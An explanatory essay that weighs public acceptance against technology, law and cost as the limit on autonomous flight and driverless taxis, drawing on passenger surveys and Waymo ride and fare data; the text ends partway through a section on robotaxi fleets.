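# Public acceptance as the limit on autonomous flight, driving and medicine

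## What does it mean for public acceptance to set the pace of autonomy?

Autonomous systems carry out a task without a person controlling or approving each action. Driverless taxis, called robotaxis, already carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, while pilotless airliners are still only prototypes and proposals. In medicine, the equivalent is software that issues a diagnosis or treatment decision without a clinician reviewing each case. How soon these systems spread depends on engineering, law, money and whether people are willing to use them. Some researchers expect that willingness to come last.

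John Hansman, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took this view of aviation in Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Fly on an Airliner Without a Pilot?* (2017). He said the issue was "Could you put paying customers in the back of that airplane?" rather than whether engineers could automate it. Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, quote the remark and conclude that there is no commercial case for developing single-pilot airliners unless passengers accept them.

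That makes acceptance necessary, which is a weaker claim than Hansman's. Airliners also need runways, but a lack of runways isn't what delays pilotless flight. Acceptance sets the pace if everything else will be ready before the public accepts autonomy.

### Autonomy, oversight and acceptance

An autonomous system can still have people overseeing it. Cars at Level 3 on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale drive themselves under certain conditions, but the driver must stay ready to take back control. The car is autonomous while it drives itself because nobody controls each action. The driver is an oversight layer, meaning any person, device or rule that can check, stop or correct an autonomous system.

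People who are willing to use one form of autonomy may not be willing to use another. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed answers from 18,603 people in 17 countries and found that acceptance of Level 3 cars depended mainly on whether people thought them useful, enjoyable and socially supported. Those people were judging a car that they could take over themselves, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

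Human oversight can also be remote. NASA researchers studied a "super-dispatcher", a trained pilot on the ground who would monitor up to a dozen single-pilot aircraft and help to fly one in trouble. Politicians can add or remove layers of oversight. In October 2026 the mayor of Minneapolis vetoed an ordinance that would have required human monitors in the driver's seat of robotaxis, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026).

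Acceptance is users' willingness to use an autonomous system, whether they say so or show it by using one. Some transport researchers use "acceptability" for people's judgement of a system before they have any experience of it, and "acceptance" for their attitudes and behaviour afterwards. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues note in *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* that researchers typically use "acceptance" for both.

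Researchers can measure willingness through stated preferences, which are what people say in a survey that they would do, or revealed preferences, which are what people do when the choice is real and has a price. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*. Surveys can cover products that nobody sells yet, and the researcher can vary the price or any other feature. But people often don't do what they said they would, a gap that economists call hypothetical bias. Records of real choices avoid this gap, but hidden traits may drive both the choice and the circumstances in which people make it. Daily robotaxi riders, for instance, may be unusually relaxed about risk, or may live where the fares are low.

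The gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do can be large. In Méango and colleagues' application, older Americans' survey answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points, while estimates based on people's actual behavior were smaller. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) includes a definition of this bias as the difference between hypothetical and actual statements of value, which allows for error in either direction. People can overstate their fear of a driverless car as well as their eagerness to try one.

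Much of the survey work on robotaxis has relied on people who had never ridden in one. Cai and Wang (2025), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed 336 people in Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs a driverless service at scale. About 60 percent of them had already used a robotaxi. They were asked to rank a robotaxi against other ways of making ten trips, using fares, waiting times and travel times from real services. Their answers are still stated preferences, since nobody had to pay for the trips, but they are much better informed than most.

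### Users, bystanders, voters, workers and professionals

"Public acceptance" tends to lump together several groups with different interests. Users ride in the vehicle or receive the diagnosis. Bystanders share a street with the system without having chosen to. Voters influence the rules, and workers could lose income to the machine. Professionals, such as pilots and doctors, have the expertise the task has so far required, so their opinions carry weight with employers and regulators. These groups overlap. An airline pilot, for example, is a professional, a worker, a voter and sometimes a passenger.

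Users and bystanders differ most in how they can say no. Users can decline to buy, but bystanders, such as a fire crew blocked by a stalled robotaxi, have no purchase to decline and usually have to object through complaints and law. In *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, Moon (2026) reports a new rule that will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Bystanders can also act directly. Nordhoff and colleagues cite research in which pedestrians deliberately stepped in front of automated vehicles to test them.

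Workers have influenced legislation in at least one state. In spring 2026 the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services, after a union representing more than 70,000 app-based drivers opposed it. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, quotes Mark Fagan, a Harvard transport specialist, as calling unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc". Cai and Wang met the same hostility on a smaller scale when only about 20 percent of the ride-hailing drivers they approached answered their survey, compared with about 50 percent of other people.

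Professionals can value automation and still oppose autonomy. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), a study from Kingston University London, questioned 15 pilots. Nearly all agreed that automation improves safety, but 80 percent opposed removing human pilots entirely.

The Massachusetts episode provides no evidence about whether people will ride. A union's victory or a legislature's nervousness can easily be mistaken for proof that they won't.

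### The four-date rule

A binding constraint on deployment is the one limit whose relaxation would bring deployment forward. The idea comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco argued that governments have little political capital and should use it on the most binding constraints on growth instead of working through a long list of reforms. Santos and Hani add in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that nobody can identify a binding constraint in isolation, because whether it binds depends on the state of the others. Similarly, a survey in which most people refuse to fly without a pilot does not show that acceptance is the binding constraint on autonomous flight unless we also know how close the aircraft is to being ready and licensed.

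Technology readiness levels, the scale engineers usually use, grade how far an invention has developed, so they don't help much with judging public acceptance. *SEL method* (2020), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists what the grades leave out: whether society is ready, what the legal situation is, and whether there is funding and a business case.

A simple rule puts all of these on one calendar. Let T be the date when the technology is good enough for a given use, L the date when the law permits it, C the date when an operator can make it pay, and A the date when enough users accept it. Deployment begins at the latest of the four:

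D = max(T, L, C, A)

In an invented example, a small pilotless plane for short regional trips is good enough in 2026 (T), profitable to run in 2027 (C) and legal in 2028 (L), but too few passengers will board it before 2031 (A). Acceptance is the binding limit because it comes last, so service starts in 2031.

| Change to the invented example | Service starts | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2031 | 0 |
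| Passengers accept in 2029 | 2029 | 2 |
| Passengers accept in 2028 | 2028 | 3 |
| Passengers accept in 2026 | 2028 | 3 |
| Law permits in 2026, passengers unchanged | 2031 | 0 |
| Passengers accept in 2026 and law permits in 2027 | 2027 | 4 |

Persuading passengers sooner gains at most three years, because the law then becomes the limit. In general, relaxing one limit can gain no more than the time between the latest date and the next latest. If the law were also not ready until 2031, neither persuading passengers nor changing the law would gain anything by itself. Critics of growth diagnostics have made a similar point. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, reports the objections that the method cannot handle cases where supply and demand are both lacking, and that halving two constraints may be better than removing one.

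A depends heavily on how much acceptance counts as "enough", which differs between uses. A few hundred robotaxis can stay busy if only a small minority of a city's residents will ride in them, but an airline has to fill a whole cabin on every departure. The same public attitudes can therefore produce an early A for one use and a late A for another. Acceptance could thus shape both the date of any single launch and the deployment order, which is the sequence in which uses, places and groups of users get autonomous systems.

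In these terms, Hansman claims that A comes last for airliners. This is a forecast, since the other dates have not arrived either. Stewart and Harris point out that American and European rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, so even a single-pilot airliner would need major legal changes. Experts disagree about T. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on automation at Duke University, told Smithsonian magazine in 2017 that airplanes could already fly themselves. Public acceptance could be the largest barrier in 2025 without being the last one overcome. The Kingston study calls it arguably the single largest barrier, but also finds that pilotless flight has yet to reach the reliability expected of airliners, one failure per billion flight hours.

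### Where the rule is too simple

The rule treats the four dates as independent, and they are not. The most awkward link runs from deployment back to acceptance. Members of Stewart and Harris's focus groups regarded single-pilot flying as "dangerous until proven safe" and wanted to see safety statistics. In the Kingston study 23 percent of passengers were willing to fly without a pilot, but 78 percent said they would be likely or highly likely to do so given a safety record better than that of human-operated aircraft. A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), cites a similar pattern on the road, where people with prior exposure to automated vehicles were more likely to accept them. (Some of that may be selection, since the willing are the first to try.)

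The demand for a safety record, taken literally, can block deployment permanently. If passengers insist on three years of safe passenger service before they will board, acceptance must come three years after deployment. But deployment can't come before acceptance, so no date satisfies both conditions. Developers can avoid this by building the record elsewhere, with bolder users or with freight. Hansman expected large autonomous aircraft to start with military cargo, and Stewart and Harris describe a 2018 proposal in the US Congress for a review of research on single-pilot cargo planes.

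A government or company that knows which date comes last may still not know what to change. Suppose the pilotless plane in the invented example can carry cargo from 2028, when the law allows it, and passengers want three years of safe cargo flights before they accept the plane. They accept it in 2031, as before. If the law allowed cargo flights in 2027 instead, passengers would accept the plane in 2030 and service would start a year sooner. Acceptance comes last in both versions, but the earlier permit brings it forward, while an advertising campaign might do nothing.

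Acceptance can also be lost. Stephen Rice, who studies passengers' attitudes at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told Smithsonian magazine that "all bets are off" if there is an accident.

Public opinion can also act through the law. In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis in the state's smaller cities. Her spokesperson said the support "was not there", according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). Formally, this delays L, the legal date. Semafor's *NY Gov. Hochul nixes plans for Waymo expansion* (2026) describes pushback from transit workers and rideshare drivers, which suggests concern about jobs more than fear of riding. If frightened voters had caused the delay, it would be fair to attribute it to public acceptance.

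Price connects A with C. Cai and Wang report that heavy subsidies brought robotaxi fares in Wuhan down to roughly a third of ordinary taxi fares. Low fares attract users sooner but delay the point at which the service pays for itself, so a company can reach A earlier by reaching C later. Even if the cars are full at these fares, that doesn't show how many people would ride at the normal fare. TNO's researchers told Science|Business that the societal factors they track all interact.

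### What would count as evidence

Lippolis lists four signs of a binding constraint, drawn from later work by Hausmann with Klinger and Wagner, and each has a counterpart in public acceptance. First, a binding constraint has a high shadow price, meaning that relaxing it slightly would be worth a lot. If acceptance were binding, operators would have to offer deep discounts before anyone boarded a machine that works as well as one run by a human. Second, changes in the constraint should change the outcome, so bookings and launches would fall after a widely reported crash even if the law and costs stayed the same. Third, people try to get around a binding constraint, so companies would likely keep a reassuring human on board even when neither engineering nor regulation requires one.

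The last sign that something is the limit is that those who need it least do best. Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's example of the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses do not, which suggests that water is scarce. Cargo aircraft are like the camels, because they carry no passengers who might object to flying without a pilot. If freight went pilotless many years before passenger flights did, that would fit the idea that public acceptance is the limit. It would also fit other explanations. For example, regulators may license freight sooner simply because a crash without passengers kills fewer people.

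Rodrik used the same story to warn that surveys asking successful firms about their main problems can mislead. Hahn was not fully persuaded. He replied that a camel would still worry about water, but he agreed that what limits existing firms may differ from what keeps new ones from appearing. Similarly, current robotaxi riders can explain what would make them ride more often, but they are a poor source on why their neighbours don't ride.

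Evidence against acceptance as the binding constraint is easier to recognise. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in ten other American cities, while opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions keeps it out of New York. On these facts, the law is the binding constraint in New York, since the service has not had the chance to fail for lack of riders. The technology might still fail there, and New Yorkers might be unusually wary passengers.

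The clearest test of whether public acceptance sets the pace is whether people use a service that works, is legal and charges a price that covers its costs. Acceptance is the limit if the seats stay empty, but if they fill as soon as a permit is granted, the permit was the obstacle, whatever people had told pollsters. Robotaxis in some cities now come close to allowing this test, although they are subsidized. It isn't yet possible for pilotless airliners because no airline sells the seats, so the evidence on Hansman's question consists almost entirely of stated preferences.

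## Would passengers board an airliner with one pilot or none?

In surveys since 2003, the share of people willing to fly without a pilot has ranged from about 10 percent to just over half. Attitudes may have softened in that time, but the researchers also questioned very different groups and asked different questions.

### Surveys of pilotless flight

S. L. MacSween-George ran the earliest known surveys in 2003, according to *Autonomous Airliners Anytime Soon?* (Vance, Bird and Tiffin, 2019). In the larger one, she questioned 200 people, mostly international travellers at Los Angeles airport. Only 10.5 percent said they would fly in an unmanned aircraft, although 50.5 percent supported letting such aircraft carry cargo.

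The 10.5 percent is an average over four groups of 50 that each read a different introduction. Three people in 50 said they would fly after reading a bare description, and eight in 50 after an emotional appeal about safety. Anyone who answered "not sure" counts as unwilling. MacSween-George also asked 120 people in the aerospace industry whether they would take a half-price ticket. Even among those who had first read about the benefits of pilotless flight, only 17 percent said they would.

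In 2011 a researcher named Tam surveyed 158 aircraft traders and Purdue University staff about pilotless airliners. About 13 percent supported an airliner that flew itself or that someone flew from the ground, but about 78 percent supported a self-flying airliner with a backup pilot on board. The sample was small and most respondents were over 50, but the same people answered both questions, so the 65-point gap reflects how much they valued having someone on board who could take over.

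Samuel Vance collected a much larger sample in October 2013, with 1,506 usable responses, but 72 percent came from people in aviation, mathematics or science. He asked them how likely they were, from 0 to 100 percent, to travel on an unmanned airliner "in the foreseeable future", then asked again after they had read a short story set in a future with pilotless airliners. Before the story, 29 percent put their chances above 50 percent, and afterwards 44 percent did. AVweb's *Research* gives a lower figure, 36 percent, for the aviation site's own readers.

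Vance and Malik's 2015 paper on this survey is usually cited for a different number, 34.8 percent. This is a Bayesian estimate, which updates earlier evidence with new data, and not the share of any group that answered. In 2003, 21 of MacSween-George's 200 travellers said yes. Adding the 433 of 1,478 people who said yes to Vance's opening question gives 454 of 1,678, or 27.1 percent. Including the answers people gave after the story raises the estimate to 34.8 percent. This treats airport travellers in 2003 and engineers in 2013 as samples of one unchanging public, and it counts the 2013 respondents twice. The 29 percent from the opening question is a better guide to what Vance's respondents thought before he described the future to them.

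The Swiss bank UBS ran the largest of the surveys that asked directly about boarding a pilotless airliner. In spring 2017 it questioned 7,940 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Australia. Seventeen percent said they were very or somewhat likely to take a pilotless flight, and 54 percent said they were unlikely to. Americans were the most willing, at 27 percent, and IBTimes UK reports that 31 percent of people aged 25 to 34 were willing. People were warier of pilotless planes than of driverless cars. Quartz notes that 30 percent told UBS in 2015 that they would be likely to ride in a self-driving car.

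UBS also asked how much cheaper a pilotless ticket would have to be for people to buy it. Half of respondents said they would not buy one at any discount. The other half might buy one at some price, far more than the 17 percent who said they were likely to take a pilotless flight. But airlines may not be able to offer the discounts these people want. According to Fox Business' *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study*, UBS estimated that U.S. fares could fall by 11 percent if airlines passed on all their savings.

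The trade article *Would You Board a Pilotless Plane?* (Persinos, 2025) dates a UBS survey of 8,000 people to June 2025, but this is probably the 2017 survey with the wrong year. *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly In a Fully Automated* (Nusca, 2017) described a UBS survey of 8,000 passengers on 7 August 2017, and *People Skeptical About Pilotless Planes* (RTTNews, 2017) reported that UBS had commissioned it that June. The 2025 article is therefore poor evidence that attitudes stayed the same for eight years.

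Survey sponsors can choose questions that suit their interests, so results that seem to conflict can both be accurate. In 2018 the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, surveyed 1,109 Americans and found 81 percent opposed to removing pilots from the cockpit. Its president later wrote in Fortune (2024) that nearly 80 percent of American adults would feel less safe on remotely operated planes. Neither figure shows how many people would refuse to board. ANSYS, which sells simulation software to aircraft makers, asked instead whether people would fly on an autonomous aircraft at any point in their lifetime. Even among people over 65, 45 percent said yes, according to Aviation Today (2019).

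Vance and his colleagues repeated the 2013 exercise in 2018, this time paying 25 cents each to 1,021 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Before reading anything, 53 percent said they were more likely than not to fly, the highest figure in any of these surveys. But the respondents were unusually young and well educated. Fifty-eight percent were between 23 and 35, and two thirds had at least a four-year degree.

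Vance and colleagues randomly varied the stories, so that pilotless cargo planes had flown safely for up to five years in some and for 10 or 25 in others. The fare discount was 15, 25 or 35 percent. Larger discounts and longer records did not make people more willing. The researchers suggest that a big discount might look like an admission of danger, but the differences between groups were probably chance, because the groups already differed in much the same way on the opening question, before anyone had seen a story. Some readers did find the story unsettling. One wrote, "Felt braver at beginning of survey than after reading short article."

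The same paper draws a rising line through the surveys from 2003 to 2018 and suggests that by about 2030 half of Americans would be willing to fly. The surveys put differently worded questions to airport travellers, aircraft traders, bank survey respondents and Mechanical Turk workers. Willingness may have grown, but these data can't separate a change in attitudes from a change in who was answering.

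### One pilot instead of two

Airlines could remove one pilot before they remove both. Research by Rice and Winter, which Stewart and Harris cite, found that people were more willing to fly with one pilot and support from the ground than with no pilot, but less willing than with two.

Stewart and Harris looked more closely at the reasons, beginning with four focus groups totalling 18 people. Nine would fly with a single pilot, six would not and three were unsure. Every group brought up the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a co-pilot alone in the cockpit deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain. People also worried that a lone pilot might have a heart attack, get tired on a long flight or make a mistake that nobody would catch. Several felt better about the idea if someone on the ground could take control, though others asked what would happen if the connection failed or a hacker got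 in.

The researchers then wrote 14 survey questions based on these worries and put them online, where 117 people in the United Kingdom responded. The key question was whether they agreed that they would be willing to take a short-haul flight with a single pilot. Of the 109 people who gave complete answers, 50 agreed (45.9 percent), 53 disagreed (48.6 percent) and six were neutral. Anybody with the link could take part, so the respondents weren't a random sample of British passengers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. The survey also didn't cover long flights, which worried the focus groups more.

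Stewart and Harris used factor analysis, a method that looks for questions that people tend to answer in the same way, and found three groups of questions:

- **The state of the pilot.** These questions asked whether people would fly if they had a guarantee that the pilot was healthy, well rested and able to manage the workload.
- **Trust in the technology.** People said whether automation could replace the second pilot, and whether success with driverless cars would reassure them.
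- **Ticket price and reputation.** This group covered fares 20 or 50 percent below normal and whether a luxury airline ran the flight.

Scores on these three factors correctly sorted 86 percent of respondents into willing, unwilling and neutral. But eight of the 14 questions already asked whether people would be willing to fly under some condition, and someone who would fly with a rested pilot, or at half price, is more likely to say that they would fly. The result is therefore better evidence of what worries people than of how well anyone could predict their behaviour.

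The most important factor is the state of the pilot. Passengers who fear that a lone pilot might collapse or turn murderous want something on board that could stop the pilot or take over. For some passengers, automation could fill that role, and Stewart and Harris suggest that airlines could advertise it as protection against another crash like Germanwings.

The fares in the survey are less realistic. Stewart and Harris report that crews account for up to 13 percent of operating costs, excluding fuel, and that pilots account for about 67 percent of crew costs on an airliner with three cabin crew. If the two pilots cost the same, removing one saves up to about 4.4 percent of those operating costs (0.13 × 0.67 ÷ 2). That would not cover a 20 percent discount, let alone 50 percent.

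An Australian poll in 2023 produced a much more negative result. The polling company Redbridge asked 1,022 adults about boarding a flight with one pilot instead of two or more, and 89 percent said they would feel less safe, including 65 percent who would feel much less safe. The Australian and International Pilots Association, a union that opposes single-pilot flights, released the results. Petersen (2023), in *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?*, doesn't say outright who paid for the poll. Only 21 percent of respondents had known about the push for smaller crews.

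The poll is compatible with Stewart and Harris's result, because a passenger can feel a little less safe with one pilot and still take the flight. The poll's closest question to actual behaviour was about booking, and 83 percent said they would be more hesitant to book. That hesitation would be bad for an airline, but the poll does not show how many people would actually book elsewhere or how small a discount would change their minds.

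### Would a better safety record change people's minds?

In the Kingston University study *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft*, 23 percent of the 312 respondents were willing to fly without a pilot, 61 percent were unlikely to board, and 16 percent were neutral or unsure. When a second question assumed a better safety record than that of human-operated aircraft, 78 percent were willing, but that question asked only whether they would consider flying.

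Many of the people who changed their answers had first said they were unlikely to board. The 78 percent is 244 people, and even if it includes everyone who had been willing or neutral, about 122 people, at least another 122 must have come from the roughly 190 who had said they were unlikely to board. So at least nearly two thirds of the apparent refusers were open to flying under the right conditions. Most of them don't seem to object to pilotless flight in principle.

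The gap does not show that 78 percent would board once the record existed. To answer the second question, people had to assume something most of them doubted, since 68 percent had low or very low confidence that a fully automated aircraft could manage every phase of a flight. In reality, they would have to hear about the record, believe it and still believe it after the first accident. "Consider" is also a weaker word than "board", and the study doesn't specify how many years or flights the record would cover.

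Vance's 2013 survey offers a partial check because he randomly varied the stories. A longer history of uneventful pilotless cargo flights raised the share willing to fly by about two points. A better cargo safety record lowered it by about one point, probably because even the favourable version sounded negative, as he and his colleagues later concluded. Both effects are much smaller than the 55-point gap in the Kingston study. Cargo flights may reassure people less than passenger flights would, but people who are asked directly may also overestimate how much a safety record would sway them.

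The Kingston results are hard to generalize to all airline passengers because 93 percent of the sample were aged 18 to 34, two thirds were men, and the researchers recruited them online and through social media. Younger people were more willing in the UBS survey, so Kingston's 23 percent may well be too high for passengers of all ages. That figure is below the 27 to 31 percent that UBS found among people under 35 in 2017. The two samples differ too much to prove that young people have become warier, but the results show no sign of growing enthusiasm.

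### How many willing passengers does an airliner need?

Suppose that 600 people fly between two cities each day and that 23 percent of them, or 138, are willing to fly without a pilot. An airline that wants to fill 85 percent of a 180-seat aircraft needs 153 passengers, so it would not have enough for even one pilotless flight a day.

The same calculation with other survey results looks like this:

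| Survey result | Willing passengers out of 600 | Flights filled to 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| MacSween-George, no pilot, 10.5% | 63 | 0 |
| UBS, no pilot, 17% | 102 | 0 |
| Kingston study, no pilot, 23% | 138 | 0 |
| Stewart and Harris, one pilot, 45.9% | 275 | 1 |
| Vance and colleagues, no pilot, 53% | 318 | 2 |
| Kingston study, no pilot but a better safety record, 78% | 468 | 3 |

Small differences in willingness matter a lot near the threshold. The first flight becomes possible when 25.5 percent of passengers are willing, just above the Kingston figure. Below that share, the airline has to attract people from other routes or fly with empty seats.

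Even this is too generous to the airline, because it assumes that all the willing passengers want to leave at the same time. If the 600 people were spread evenly over four departures, each flight would have only about 35 willing passengers, enough to fill 19 percent of the seats. Many people also travel with others, and a couple will stay off the plane if one of them refuses. A passenger who is willing to fly without a pilot may still prefer a flight with two, so the airline would probably have to offer a lower fare.

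Vehicle size matters a lot because everyone on board has to accept the same crew. A robotaxi needs only one willing customer at a time, and the same 138 people could supply eight passengers for each of 17 daily flights in a nine-seat plane.

The calculation could also be too pessimistic. Passengers can easily refuse a single-pilot flight while another airline flies the same route with two. The president of the Australian pilots' union warned that airlines with smaller crews would lose customers to competitors. If every airline changed at once, passengers would have to choose between a single-pilot flight and staying at home, and more of them would probably fly, though none of the surveys included that choice.

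### Air taxis, cargo planes and emergency landings

Pilotless air taxis need far fewer willing passengers than airliners do. China's aviation regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, an electric aircraft with two passenger seats and no pilot, in October 2023. In March 2025 the regulator issued the first certificates allowing companies to fly paying passengers in the aircraft. Until then, nobody could legally sell a ticket, however many people wanted one. Finding two willing people for each flight is comparatively easy, so acceptance is unlikely to be the main limit on a small sightseeing service. It is less clear whether such flights can cover their costs.

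In the United States, Boeing's subsidiary Wisk is developing a four-seat air taxi that would fly itself under supervision from the ground. It needs certification from the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires evidence that the aircraft is safe, so the immediate constraints are technical and legal. Public acceptance could matter more later, if Wisk wants to serve ordinary commuters instead of just the most adventurous passengers.

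The public shows some signs of warming to air taxis in general. In NATS's *Aviation Index 2025* (2025), a survey for Britain's air traffic control company, 40 percent of 1,217 adults said they would be likely to use a flying taxi in their area, up from 34 percent a year earlier. This is better evidence of a trend than the surveys of pilotless airliners because NATS asked the same question in both years, but it didn't specify whether the taxi would have a pilot. The main reasons for not wanting to use one were safety, cost and distrust of the technology. YouGov's *Future Flight Survey 2024 Report* (2024) found that people would feel more comfortable in an electric air taxi once the aircraft had been in use for some time.

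Autonomous cargo planes don't need passengers. In October 2026 Reliable Robotics began flying a modified Cessna Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport, where the company says the plane taxied, took off and landed autonomously. Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, explains that the flights belong to a three-year programme that gathers data for the FAA's certification standards. The programme may also allow commercial services such as regional cargo before the aircraft is certified. Certification and the technical evidence behind it limit this cargo service, rather than the public's willingness to fly without a pilot.

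Emergency autoland takes over when a pilot cannot fly. Garmin's system for small aircraft, which the FAA first certified in 2020, chooses an airport, flies there and lands. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. In December 2025 it landed a King Air turboprop near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. Passengers have little reason to refuse it, because without it there may be nobody to fly the plane in an emergency. The limit on its spread is the cost of equipping aircraft and certifying the system for each model.

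Many airliners can already land automatically too, but their pilots have to set up the landing. Retired captain John Cox, whom Nusca quotes, says these aircraft can touch down, follow the centre of the runway and brake, but cannot turn off the runway by themselves. A system that could land an airliner without help from the crew would address the focus groups' fear of a lone pilot having a heart attack, and might do more than cheaper tickets to make passengers accept single-pilot flights.

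Even if every passenger were willing to fly with one pilot, airlines would still have to wait for the law to change and for evidence that it is safe. American law requires two pilots on an airliner. In Europe, manufacturers have proposed a smaller step called extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot flies during cruise while the other rests. The European regulator concluded in 2025 that nobody had adequately shown this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

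## Why do robotaxis find riders when most people say they would not ride?

Nobody sells seats on a pilotless airliner, but people in more than a dozen American cities can order a taxi with no driver. That makes it possible to compare what people say about driverless cars with what they pay for. About seven in ten Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in one, yet Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

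### What the surveys asked

In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from a panel that represents the American adult population. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 7 percent would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car and 16 percent would be somewhat comfortable. Another 71 percent would be not too or not at all comfortable, including 43 percent who answered "not at all."

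The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey questioned 8,567 adults in February and March. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that about 7 percent had ridden in an autonomous vehicle and 24.7 percent would feel somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in one. The second figure is close to Pew's combined 23 percent, but the Heartbeat survey also offered a neutral answer, so the remaining three quarters were not all uncomfortable.

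Both surveys probably overstate how many people have ridden in a robotaxi. The United States has more than 260 million adults, so Pew's 5 percent would be about 13 million people. Waymo predicted in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it would pass 20 million lifetime trips by the end of that year, and it would have added three or four million by the time of the Pew survey. That is fewer than two trips for each person who claims to have ridden, or three to four if they usually travelled in pairs. Other American companies have carried far fewer people. Some respondents were probably thinking of something else, such as a friend's Tesla with driver assistance on.

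People can also be willing to ride without being comfortable. Among those who told Pew they had ridden in a driverless car, only 40 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so. The other 60 percent had presumably ridden anyway, so a question about comfort misses some people who would ride.

YouGov came closer to asking about a real choice when it polled 1,002 American adults in August 2025. If a taxi with a human driver and a driverless one were equally priced and convenient, 78 percent said they would take the human driver and 9 percent the driverless car. The poll also found that 53 percent would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, 29 percent would be comfortable only in good weather, and 11 percent would be comfortable in any conditions.

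About 40 percent could imagine being comfortable in a driverless taxi at least some of the time, but most of them would still rather have a driver. They would choose the taxi with a driver if the two were otherwise identical, but might take the driverless one if it were closer.

### How many people ride

Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in 15 cities. Others count 13 or 14 cities, partly because some treat San Francisco and San José as one market.

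Waymo has used the same round number since late March. FutureSearch, a site that publishes automated forecasts, estimates that the true figure in November was between 550,000 and 700,000, because Waymo's fleet and mileage had both grown. Even 700,000 is well short of the company's target. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February that Waymo would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026).

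California has more precise numbers because companies must report their rides to the state Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, a record and 50 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, California accounts for between 50 and 70 percent of Waymo's rides nationwide.

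Ars Technica (2026) reported in July that Waymo could not yet charge Californians for trips in its new Ojai vehicle because it was still waiting for a state decision. But most of the fleet was older Jaguars, and passengers paid to ride in those.

### What riders pay

Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, has studied Waymo's fares in San Francisco twice. In June 2025 it found that Waymo cost 31 percent more than Uber and 41 percent more than Lyft, even though Waymo's customers waited longest. Automotive World's *Obi releases first in-depth analysis of Waymo’s entry into the rideshare market* describes data on nearly 90,000 rides and a survey of more than 500 people, in which 70 percent of those who had tried Waymo preferred it.

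Obi repeated the exercise between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026 with nearly 95,000 rides. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives the average fares:

| Service | Average fare | How much more Waymo cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | – |
| Uber | $17.47 | 13% |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 27% |
| Tesla, with a safety monitor on board | $8.17 | 141% |

Paying more for a robotaxi is evidence of preferring it, because the rider gives up money to make that choice. If a passenger could take an Uber for $17.47 but chooses a Waymo for $19.69, the Waymo must be worth at least $2.22 more to that passenger on that trip. Someone who tells a pollster that they prefer a human driver gives up nothing. The fares alone would prove little, since any company can charge too much, but hundreds of thousands of people pay them each week.

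The premium covers everything that distinguishes a Waymo from an Uber, including the car and the privacy. For some passengers, the missing driver is an attraction. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey in which 56 percent of women in Waymo's service areas worried more about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by a human driver, which leaves up to 44 percent who did not. Quoted fares also don't normally include tips, so a passenger who would have tipped the Uber driver $2.22 pays no premium.

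The Tesla fares are hard to interpret. Some riders chose Waymo over a much cheaper Tesla with a person on board, but they may just have been in a hurry. Tesla had about 156 cars to Waymo's roughly 1,000, and its customers waited longer.

A company with few cars can charge a lot by serving only the people who want the service most, but as it adds cars, it has to attract people who are less keen. Waymo's weekly rides rose from about 250,000 in April 2025 to about 450,000 that December, according to estimates from FutureSearch and the investment research firm Sacra, while its price premium over Uber fell from 31 to 13 percent. TaxiPoint attributes part of that drop to lower Waymo prices, and Uber and Lyft also raised theirs. The premium therefore shows that some people strongly prefer a Waymo, but not how many people would ride if there were five times as many cars.

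### How a small minority can fill a fleet

A robotaxi needs only one willing passenger at a time, so the number of willing people and how often they travel matter more than their share of the population.

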